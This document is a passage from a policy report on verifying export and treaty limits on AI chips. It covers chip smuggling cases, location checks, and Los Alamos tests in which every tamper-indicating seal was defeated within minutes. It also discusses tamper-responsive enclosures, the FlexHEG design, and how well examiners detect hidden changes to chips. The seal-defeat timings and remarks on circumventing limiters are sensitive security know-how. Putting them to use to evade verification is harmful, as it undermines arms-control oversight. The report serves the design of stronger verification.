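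Smuggling is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it at the Senate hearing on 3 December. The sums in the prosecutions have grown. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the arrest of a company owner in California. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports the largest case, which began in March 2026 when prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, over servers worth $2.5 billion. That would be about 60,000 chips, at roughly $40,000 per chip including the server. A new indictment, unsealed on 8 December, added a Chinese executive who allegedly worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The courts have not yet tested these allegations.

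Prosecutors say the servers in this case passed US inspections after they had already gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If that is true, the problem was a low $m$, the chance in the earlier formula for visits that an inspector who looks will recognise the violation. More visits would not have helped, because even a hundred a year detect almost nothing when $m$ is close to zero. A larger sample would not have helped either, because examining one item is enough when all the goods are missing.

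An inspector could confirm a chip's identity more reliably if the chip held a secret key and used it to respond to a challenge from the inspector's own equipment. This would be much stronger evidence than a label. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need the chip maker's cooperation for such a test, but it could compel that cooperation more easily than an international inspectorate could.

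### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The alternative to sending people is to have the chips report where they are. The usual method sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after a time $t$ proves that the chip is no further away than

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 km of the server that asked. Delays on the way can make a chip seem further off than it is, but they can't make it seem closer. Chips that answer quickly are therefore cleared, and slow or silent ones need an explanation.

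Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, which are more than 1,000 km apart. But an inspector could not use it to identify which building a chip was in, or therefore to confirm that a pod had stayed together.

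On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company is responding to the risk of smuggling and diversion. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), the software tracks GPU locations using signal timing and server data, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

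If 1% of those GPUs don't respond on a given day because of repairs or power cuts, somebody has to account for about 1,000 chips. A company with a help desk could manage that, but it would be a lot for BIS. Physically checking all the GPUs once a year would take 100 inspectors at Shavit's rate.

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence bill, would require some form of chip tracking. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. The industry's main US trade group opposed it that month, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a different account from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill. He says Nvidia representatives told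 him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the requirements were feasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its announcement 18 days later makes Foster's account easier to believe.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the requirement might not come until December 2027. The department could choose any of several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice to be worth much. The earlier arithmetic supports this for violations that an owner can reverse quickly. Surprise matters less for chips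 that have left the country for good, since even a scheduled audit would find them missing, provided the auditor could identify the chips.

None of these mechanisms checks what a chip can do, so an owner could remove the throttle from a chip's pod while the chip kept reporting accurately from its licensed address.

### A limiter that did not last

Export rules have mostly relied on manufacturers to build chips that lack a capability when they leave the factory. There is no public evidence that anyone has restored an H800's links to full speed. This may be because the slowdown is permanent or because buyers had little reason to try reversing it. It is hard to know which, since Nvidia has said little about how it slowed the links.

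A restriction that Nvidia added to its gaming cards has a much worse record. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up the cards, Nvidia released a model that ran at roughly half speed when it detected the calculation for mining Ether. Other programs ran normally. In this report's terms, this was a hardware-enforced use restriction. It was harder to build than a plain speed limit because the card had to detect which calculation it was running.

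Nvidia's mining limit on the first model failed within about three weeks because of a mistake by Nvidia. Nvidia put a stronger version on later cards. By August 2021 miners had restored the limited cards to about 70% of their full mining speed, and by May 2022 they had restored most models to full speed, at no extra cost to the owners. The stronger version held completely for a few months and partly for about a year, against hobbyists and small companies who stood to gain a few dollars a day per card.

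Data centre chips are better protected than gaming cards, and a limit built into the silicon should be harder to remove than the mining limiter was. But a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would have far more money and skill than the miners, and it would keep its success secret. The public learned that the mining limiter had failed because the people who defeated it advertised it.

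## Tests of seals and tamper-evident enclosures

Treaty inspectors need a way to detect interference even after the owner has put everything back. They usually use a seal, such as a loop of wire through a cabinet latch, a strip of brittle film over a port, or a small battery-powered box inside the door. A lock resists or delays entry, while a seal only records it, according to *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston 2005). The record is useful only if someone who knows what an intact seal looks like comes back to check it. Johnston uses "defeat" to mean getting past a seal without the inspector noticing, so tearing it off does not count as defeating it.

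Seals are tamper-evident, meaning they record tampering, whereas tamper-responsive devices react to it by erasing their keys or disabling themselves. Johnston rejects the term "tamper-proof", which vendors use to advertise products, because nobody can prove that a device is invincible, and because a seal that nobody could tamper with could not record tampering.

### The Los Alamos tests

*Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied 244 seal designs in detail and defeated all of them. Half of the designs were used for critical, high-security purposes, and 46 were in use somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards. The figures below are for the fastest attack on each seal, by one practised person with simple tools.

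| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat one seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first seal | $78 | $5 |
| Supplies for each further seal of that kind | $0.62 | $0.05 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. The most expensive designs cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Electronic seals were not substantially better than mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was visibly damaged.

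Becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it, so the table understates the effort needed for a first attempt. This extra effort offers little protection against a data centre owner, who can buy the same seals and practise for months.

An inspectorate would most want to know $m$, the chance that an inspector who looks at a defeated seal recognises that it has been defeated. Johnston notes that clients are rarely willing to pay for the last steps of an assessment, in which the team would rigorously test its attacks and countermeasures. Two small experiments give a hint of how large $m$ might be. At a conference on security seals, 72 tamper-detection experts tried to tell which food and drug packages an undergraduate had tampered with, and they did no better than guessing. In another test, volunteers who compared genuine and counterfeit impressions of ancient-style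 clay seals were wrong nearly a third of the time and called far too many of the impressions fake.

Suppose each of the 78 pods at a site has one seal on its throttle, and an inspector recognises a defeated seal only 5% of the time. An owner who tampers with one pod has a 5% chance of being caught at the next check. If the owner tampers with all 78, the chance rises to 98%, but only if each seal gives the inspector an independent chance to notice. That is doubtful, because an attack that fools an inspector once will probably fool the same inspector 78 times, in which case the chance stays near 5%. At the median speed in the Los Alamos tests, one person could defeat all 78 seals in less than an hour.

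### Better checks and seals that hold a secret

*New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) reports that about 60% of the attacks in the same tests had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and another 27% had feasible but more difficult ones. Most of the countermeasures changed how people installed and checked the seal rather than the seal itself. For instance, most inspectors have no genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking, and giving them one is inexpensive. These figures don't measure how many more defeated seals inspectors would catch by using the countermeasures.

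Checking seals well takes substantial training, many samples of attacked seals and extensive practice. Johnston and colleagues found that many users would not or could not spend the time and money. A treaty inspectorate might be willing and able to, since checking seals would be a large part of its job. Johnston concluded that a modest seal used carefully detects tampering better than a sophisticated one used poorly.

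Seals are also harder to rely on in treaty monitoring than in a warehouse, because the inspected state owns the site, has a nation's resources and is alone with the seals most of the time. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) point out in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* that inspectors may even have to watch while the host's own staff install the seals. Few seals are designed for an installer who may be cheating. One remedy they suggest is a "choose or keep" rule, in which the inspectors pick at random which seals go on the doors and which they take away to examine. If the host slips one doctored seal into a batch of ten and the inspectors pick one for a door, there is a nine in ten chance that the doctored seal goes to their laboratory, which must then be able to recognise it.

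The Los Alamos team also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which start out holding a secret that only the inspectors know and erase it when anyone opens the container. An inspector who finds the secret missing or wrong knows that someone has been inside. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until someone looks, which gives the intruder time to hide it. One anti-evidence prototype cost less than $8 in parts and shows the time of opening with a two-letter code for that minute, one of 169 possible codes. An intruder who guessed the code would be right about 0.6% of the time. A two-byte secret would cut that to 1 in 65,536.

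Those odds apply only to guessing. Johnston expects that people will always be able to defeat any seal, including his own designs. With the electronic versions, nobody can reliably tell a dead battery from tampering.

### What the IAEA uses now

The IAEA has relied on seals longer than any other inspectorate. Since the 1960s, its standard seal has been a copper and brass capsule that closes around a wire and has unique markings inside. To verify one, an inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna. The model replacing it is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and the inspector can check it on the spot by comparing new photographs with three taken at installation (Wagman, in *Small device, big effect*).

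Speed and cost were one reason for the change, and age was another. The longer a seal stays in place, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack on it, and the longer a design stays in service, the more an adversary can exploit any weakness in it. White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, therefore recommend replacing both seals and designs periodically. In 2020 the IAEA published about 40 requirements for a new seal. Its staff described the task as balancing cost, security and usability for a seal deeply ingrained in the agency's culture (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021, *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*).

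In its August 2025 report to member states, the IAEA said that the new passive seal was still gradually replacing the older one and that a new electronic seal had reached eight facilities in four countries. Laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a storage area, were running at five facilities, where they can replace sealing each cask separately. The IAEA's electronic seals, cameras and other field instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time. That figure is based on equipment failures, so it does not measure whether anyone fooled the devices.

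Even this level of reliability would leave inspectors with work to do in a data centre. If each of 78 pods had an electronic seal that sent a daily "all OK" signal, and one signal in 1,000 failed to arrive, inspectors would have to investigate about 28 missing signals a year.

Passive seals avoid this, but inspectors have to visit to check them. The IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021. Monthly checks of one seal per pod at 100 data centres would total 93,600 a year. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector per year, that would take about 94 inspectors, or about 31 if the checks were quarterly.

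It is also hard to make a seal that reacts strongly to tampering but to nothing else. White and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories built a plastic seal whose multicoloured filling turns black when air gets in, as it did when they pulled out the wire. But of 83 prototypes, one changed colour by mistake soon after assembly, and four more did so when staff threaded the wire through. Even untouched seals could darken enough within three or four months to look tampered with. Heat sped up the darkening, which is a drawback for seals used near servers.

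### Enclosures for computing hardware

A seal on a cabinet door protects cables and throttles, but a limit inside the chip or its firmware needs an enclosure around the electronics. Banks and governments have used such enclosures for decades to protect small computers that store secret keys. The US standard for these devices, FIPS 140, has four levels. Level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as a seal or a special coating. At level 3 the device must erase its keys when someone opens a cover, and at level 4 it must detect penetration from any direction.

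Four Level 4 devices were on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Researchers did break an older IBM model, but the best-known attack on it, from the University of Cambridge in 2001, exploited its software without tampering with the enclosure. The makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't judge how well the current models would resist a government. Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

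These enclosures cannot be used around AI chips without modification. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, far more than a key-storage device, so its enclosure must let that heat out without letting a tool in. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the coolant pipes through a protected section of the wall, or keeping a closed loop of coolant inside and exchanging heat at the boundary.

AI servers already have a weaker form of protection. Many modern processors include an isolated area that runs software out of the owner's reach and signs statements about what is running. Cloud customers use it to protect their data from the cloud company. Nvidia doesn't claim that its version withstands sophisticated physical tampering. In 2025, university teams with physical access and cheap equipment extracted protected secrets from current Intel and AMD server processors.

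Under a treaty, the inspected party has physical access to the machines. It can practise on identical ones, take as long as it likes and throw away any it ruins. If it obtains the key a chip uses to sign its reports, it can sign a false report that the limit is in force. A signed report from an unprotected machine is therefore only slightly more reliable than the owner's own claim. Petrie and Aarne would still use such reports, combined with tamper evidence, other sensors and intelligence work, while better hardware is being developed.

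### Keys made from the enclosure itself

Most tamper-responsive devices need a battery because their sensors must keep working when the power is off. Another approach derives the key from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing leaves small random differences in the enclosure, such as in the electrical properties of a wire mesh embedded in its wall. The device measures these differences each time it starts and computes its key from the result, so it never has to store the key. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, and the device can no longer produce the key, even if nothing was monitoring the enclosure at the time.

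Chips already derive keys in this way from irregularities in their own memory circuits. Doing this with an enclosure around an AI chip is still a proposal, and Petrie and Aarne list several difficulties. Producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless active sensors help. The key also passes through ordinary circuits when the device uses it, and an attacker might read it there. Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something that the key unlocks, such as its firmware. One leaked copy of that firmware, perhaps from a single dishonest employee of the chip maker, could make every disabled chip usable again.

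### The FlexHEG design

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the main reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design, in which each AI chip shares an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt, record or block it. If someone breaches the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the keys on both chips and can also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues call the enclosure tamper-proof, but the design they describe is tamper-responsive.

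The guarantee processor could enforce a capability restriction by controlling connections between chips. It could encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which would enforce a fixed set of chips without any inspection of cables. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take computing equivalent to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and that dedicated circuits might do better. Because the rules would be programmable, the same hardware could enforce a bandwidth cap one year and a use restriction the next. The forbidden capability would be present but disabled, and whoever authorised the updates could restore it.

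FlexHEG was mostly a design when its designers described it in 2025. The only prototype monitored a chip's power consumption from outside. No complete device existed, so there were no published attacks on one. If the guarantee processor and enclosure were built into new chips, it would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started serious work until older chips no longer mattered for frontier development. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker but easier to undo. Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than circuits spread across the chip, but is also a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much routing all of the chip's traffic through that processor would slow the chip.

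### Evidence or self-destruction

Ansari argues that hardware for an AI treaty should meet the IAEA verification standard of tamper-evident assurance, and should not aim for absolute tamper-proofing. Petrie and his co-authors accept that tamper evidence is sufficient for verifying what has already happened, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. For promises about the future, they want chips that disable themselves. The disagreement is partly about what the hardware is for and partly practical, depending on how often inspectors come, how chips get repaired and who built the enclosure.

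With monthly checks, working seals at the 78-pod site would reveal a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B before it finished. A run of $10^{24}$ operations would finish about two weeks before inspectors found the broken seals. Tamper evidence is therefore enough when the forbidden project takes longer than the interval between checks, and for shorter projects it is useful as a deterrent.

Tamper evidence does not stop an owner who no longer cares about being detected. In December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex and expelled the inspectors. The seals worked, since everyone knew at once, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. Self-disabling hardware is meant for this case. At 2025 prices the site's chips would be worth about $300 million, and a government that broke open the enclosures would be left with no usable chips. In Avenhaus's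 terms, this adds to the penalty and removes part of the gain, without anyone having to impose a sanction.

Yet self-disabling hardware works only if its enclosure holds, and Petrie and Aarne themselves doubt that it would hold against nation-state attackers. If defeating an enclosure cost as much as the chip inside, freeing a pod of 128 H100s would cost about $4 million, which is trivial for a government. Freeing 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion, and an operation of that size would be hard to keep secret. Self-disabling hardware could thus seriously hinder a large breakout but do little to prevent a small violation. Inspectors would still have to visit to check whether anyone had defeated the enclosures.

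Repairs affect the two designs differently. If, for illustration, 5% of chips failed each year, the site of 9,984 chips would lose about 500 a year, or ten a week. With a tamper-evident enclosure around each pod, the owner could leave failed chips in place until the next monthly visit, when there would be about 42 to replace. The inspectors would watch the staff open roughly 32 of the 78 pods and then seal them again, which is tedious but possible.

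Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody ever open a self-disabling enclosure, so the owner would have to include spare chips from the start. To have 64 chips still working after four years at this failure rate, an enclosure would need about 79, or 23% more. At a failure rate of 1%, it would need 67. Spares are unnecessary if each chip has its own enclosure, because the owner can throw away a failed chip along with its enclosure. Self-disabling designs therefore suit single chips, and tamper-evident ones suit whole pods, which are few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But single-chip enclosures depend most on the chip maker's cooperation, so they will be the slowest to arrive.

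A false alarm also does more damage if the device acts on it. A seal that darkens by mistake wastes some of an inspector's time, while an enclosure that fires by mistake destroys a chip worth about $30,000. If one in 1,000 did so each year, a site with 10,000 chips would lose ten, which its owner could probably tolerate. Governments are likely to worry more about who else could trigger the destruction. The FlexHEG designers propose keeping the destruction circuit separate from everything that communicates, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. However, their design can also require a firmware update about every three months, and the chip stops working without it. If the United States and China each had to approve every update, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing.

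The question of who makes the enclosure remains. The inspected state would suspect that a device built by its rival was spying on it, and the rival would suspect that a device built by the inspected state had a hidden weakness. The choose-or-keep rule largely addresses this problem for cheap seals, because inspectors and hosts can each take dozens apart. Petrie and Aarne also propose published designs, guarantee processors from several manufacturers that check one another's results, and monitoring of the supply chain by all parties.

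The same rule is much more expensive for enclosed AI chips. Dismantling 300 of the site's chips, about enough to catch a fraud affecting 1% of the total, would destroy roughly $9 million of hardware. The examiners would also have to recognise a hidden weakness in the silicon, which is considerably harder than spotting a bad seal.

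## Tests of whether examiners can find a hidden function

How well examiners can find something hidden in a chip depends largely on what they can compare it with. In the most informative public test, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023), examiners had a complete drawing of every chip. The test was whether they could detect changes a factory had secretly made during manufacturing. The researchers assumed that the original design contained nothing hidden, so the examiners only had to decide whether each chip matched its drawing.

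### Chips compared with their drawings

The team could not alter finished chips, so it altered their design files instead. One member, Thorben Moos, had designed several chips for his doctorate and had both the chips and the files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He changed the files after the factory had made the chips, and the examiners looked for the differences without knowing what he had changed or where. The changes concerned standard cells, small ready-made blocks of transistors that each perform a simple logical operation. Each chip had ten changes, which made it look as if someone had added four cells and replaced six. Across all the chips, the changes affected 40 of 3.4 million cells.

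Puschner and colleagues examined chips from four generations of manufacturing process. The generations are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means finer features. The examiners milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layers, and took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compared the pictures with the design file, cell by cell.

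| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging | Software analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

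The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells, about 14 for every real change found, and someone would have to look at each of them. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck can hide a whole row of cells.

Finding all 30 changes on the three older chips is a very good result, although it is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures with a better algorithm in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and missed none of the inserted changes. They also found that some cells with different functions look alike in such pictures. Designers can identify these cells in advance and leave them out of a sensitive chip.

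### From one square millimetre to an AI chip

The 28 nm process dates from about 2010. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips in processes about five generations newer, and these chips are far bigger than the test chips. An H100 has an area of 814 mm², so at the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope running continuously would take about 3.5 years to image one layer. If the finer features required pixels half as wide, it would take about 14 years. At the test's rate of false alarms per square millimetre, the software would wrongly flag roughly 300,000 cells, and checking each for one minute would take 5,000 hours.

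More microscopes and cleaner rooms would help with all of this, but it is less clear whether the images would be good enough. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026) reviewed 187 papers on working out a chip's circuit from the finished hardware or its configuration files. Among the papers on physical chips, most of those that named a manufacturing process dealt with 28 nm or older. Only four covered FinFETs, the type of transistor in the H100, and none covered the type that followed around 2022. The survey concludes that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. It also tried to reproduce the results of the 30 papers that had published their tools or data, and succeeded for seven.

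The public record probably understates what governments can do. Karadağ and colleagues note that the equipment costs millions of dollars and that most practical use is in national security. American and Chinese inspectors may therefore have better methods than the literature describes, but neither side could easily show the other how reliable its methods are.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so examiners learn nothing directly about any chip that stays in service. If the designer hid the function, every copy has it, and examiners could find it by taking apart one chip, or a few in case the preparation damages some. If only some copies have it, examiners need a random sample. To catch an alteration to 1% of the chips at a site with 9,984, they would need to sample about 295, by the earlier calculation. At 3.5 years per chip, imaging the sample would take about 1,000 years of microscope time.

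X-rays can image the inside of a chip without destroying it, but so far only in tiny volumes. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip, equivalent to a cube about a hundredth of a millimetre on each side. The scan took just over ten hours, though by the paper's estimate two would have been enough. According to the same paper, the industry has no great options for fast, non-destructive in-house imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nm.

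### Ten years with Huawei's source code

Britain gave its examiners more information and much more time. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, opened a centre in Banbury to examine the products it sold to British network operators. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014, a board under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, oversaw the work. Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

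The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* said that the centre's work gave assurance that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board offered "only limited assurance", and it did not raise that level again. The lower assurance was not due to the examiners, whose analysis the board's *Annual Report 2020* calls world-class. With about 39 staff, the centre completed 42 product evaluations and four studies of whole networks in 2019.

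One difficulty was knowing whether the source code the examiners had read matched the program in the product. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into the program that runs on the equipment, so the centre had to show that the source code produced the shipped program. By the end of 2019 it had done this for eight product builds, each as a special project. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so the examiners had to repeat much of their work for what was nominally one product.

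The code was also poor. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and businesses to the network, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. The NCSC did not believe that interference by the Chinese state had caused the defects, but this did not reassure it much, because an attacker who knows about an accidental flaw may be able to use it to shut down a network as effectively as a deliberate one. The number of flaws reported rose sharply that year, which the NCSC attributed mainly to better examiners and some badly written components. The count therefore depended as much on the examiners as on the equipment, and nobody could tell how many flaws remained.

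The board could therefore say that it understood the defects in the installed equipment fairly well, but not that future versions would be safe. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, the company began replacing American components, and the centre expected to need much more effort to examine the new hardware. The sanctions also covered the centre, delaying some of its purchases of testing tools until a separate company took over the centre in November 2020. Tighter US rules in 2020 made the NCSC doubt that it could give enough assurance about some products, and that July the British government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. The board's *Annual Report 2021* records progress on matching code to products and on repairs, but "no overall improvement" in software quality.

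An AI treaty would have the same problem with any limit that depends on firmware, the basic software that controls a device. If the treaty covered twelve types of device, each with new firmware every three months, inspectors would have to examine 48 versions a year, slightly more than the Huawei centre's 42 product evaluations in 2019. Freezing the firmware for years at a time would help, as would keeping the limit in something that needs very little code.

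### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025 the Oslo public transport operator Ruter examined two electric buses without having their source code. It put a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter wanted to find out whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether anyone could control the buses remotely.

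Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras had no internet connection. But the Yutong bus had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, that gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. The manufacturer used this access for software updates and diagnostics, and in theory could also use it to stop the bus. The older VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

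Ruter found a capability and did not claim that anyone had misused it. The result would prove a violation of a rule that banned outside links, whatever Yutong intended. It would not settle whether a restriction on use had been broken, because remote updates are an ordinary feature of modern vehicles. The finding that the cameras were offline is weaker evidence because it depends on a thorough search, and Ruter gives no estimate of the chance that it missed something.

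Ruter could also act on the result without settling the question of trust. The Yutong bus had only one route to the outside, so Ruter could put a firewall on it and delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them. The capability would remain, but outside equipment would block it, much as a throttle at the edge of an AI pod would. Ruter warned that later generations of buses would be more integrated and harder to secure. The same is likely true of AI servers, so a treaty would do well to limit how many routes out a pod may have.

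### The accusation against the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and proof regarding alleged "backdoor" risks. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and statements by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

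In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contain hidden controls and argued that such controls would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also distinguished hidden controls from optional software that customers choose to run. These are reasonable arguments against building a backdoor, but a company would make them whether or not it had built one, so they should not change a suspicious regulator's mind much.

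The two sides had no agreed way to settle the matter. The regulator did not say what proof would satisfy it, and Nvidia offered no design files or independent examination of the H20. China could obtain the chips and take some apart, but without trusted design files its examiners would have had to work out what billions of transistors were for. Nvidia has since released software that tracks where its GPUs are, which shows that they can support location checks but not whether the H20 contained a secret one.

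A Chinese customer could still have done what Ruter did and controlled every connection between the servers and the outside world. That would have made a remote command much harder to deliver, but it would not have proved that the chip had no function that such a command could trigger.

### What each examiner had to work with

| Case | What the examiners had | What they could ask | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
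| Puschner and colleagues | Chips and a design file assumed to be honest | Does the chip match the design? | Found 37 of 40 changes |
| Huawei centre | Source code, products and the maker's cooperation for ten years | Are the products safe to rely on? | "Limited assurance" |
| Ruter | Two finished buses | Can anyone reach the controls from outside? | Yes for one bus, no for the other |
| H20 | Assertions, and chips without a trusted design | Does the chip contain a secret function? | Unresolved |

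Examiners with more information did not reliably reach clearer answers. Ruter had the least paperwork of the three examiners who reached a result, yet its result was the easiest to act on. This was because it asked about one physical property of a fairly simple system, while the Huawei centre had to judge large, changing products against everything that might go wrong with them. This favours narrow capability restrictions, such as a cap on one link, over a general promise that a chip has no dangerous functions.

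### Matching a chip to a vetted design

The test by Puschner and colleagues started from an honest design, which is what the H20 dispute lacked. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly from RAND, address that gap with what they call hardware design attestation. The method has to establish three things:

1. The chip matches its layout, the drawing from which the factory worked. Examiners take a random sample of chips, remove the layers one at a time and scan each layer.
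2. The layout matches the circuit description, the code in which engineers specify what the chip does, and contains nothing extra.
3. The circuit description has no hidden or forbidden function.

A verified chip layout could help check a capability restriction by giving an upper limit on a link's speed, whereas timing the link gives only a lower bound. The layout shows how many bits the link can move in each tick of the chip's clock, and multiplying that by the highest clock speed gives the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a designer's stated performance this way, with the clock speed measured separately, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

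Each of the three matches has unsolved parts. Puschner and colleagues tested only part of the first, since they imaged the lowest layers but not the wiring above, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose to save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning all the copies at once. At about $30,000 a chip, 100 copies would cost $3 million, which a government could easily afford. Getting enough microscopes would be harder, because at the speed of the 28 nm test, scanning 100 layers of an H100 would take roughly 350 years of microscope time, or somewhat less since the upper layers have coarser features.

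To match the layout to the circuit description, examiners could reconstruct the circuit from the scans, though Karadağ and colleagues think this reconstruction will always need some correction by hand. Examiners could instead rerun the design software and see whether it produces the same layout, but the software may give a different result each time, and designing one modern chip can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list this matching problem as an open research challenge.

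Vetting the circuit description may be the hardest part. Most hardware security research assumes that the designer is trustworthy and the factory may not be, whereas under a treaty one side would suspect both. The designer could publish the design, disclose it under technical protections, or let a company that both sides trust vet it. Nvidia would presumably resist the first two. Baker and colleagues reply that disclosure might do less harm than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs, but this is unlikely to reassure the owner. Experts would then have to search the design for weaknesses, as the Huawei centre did with software, or prove mathematically that it does only what it should. Such proofs are practical for small designs but very laborious for large ones.

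Even a perfect match does not cover the firmware, which the maker can usually update, so the inspectors would also need a way to revoke the keys that authorise updates. Baker and colleagues conclude that it will probably remain possible to circumvent verification built into chips, or into devices attached to them, until research on problems like these makes substantial progress.

Examiners could reduce most of these problems by scanning only the part of the chip that enforces the limit. At the speed of the 28 nm test, scanning one layer of a 1 mm² component would take about a day and a half. But examiners would also have to confirm that the rest of the chip cannot work without that component, which requires at least some knowledge of the whole design.

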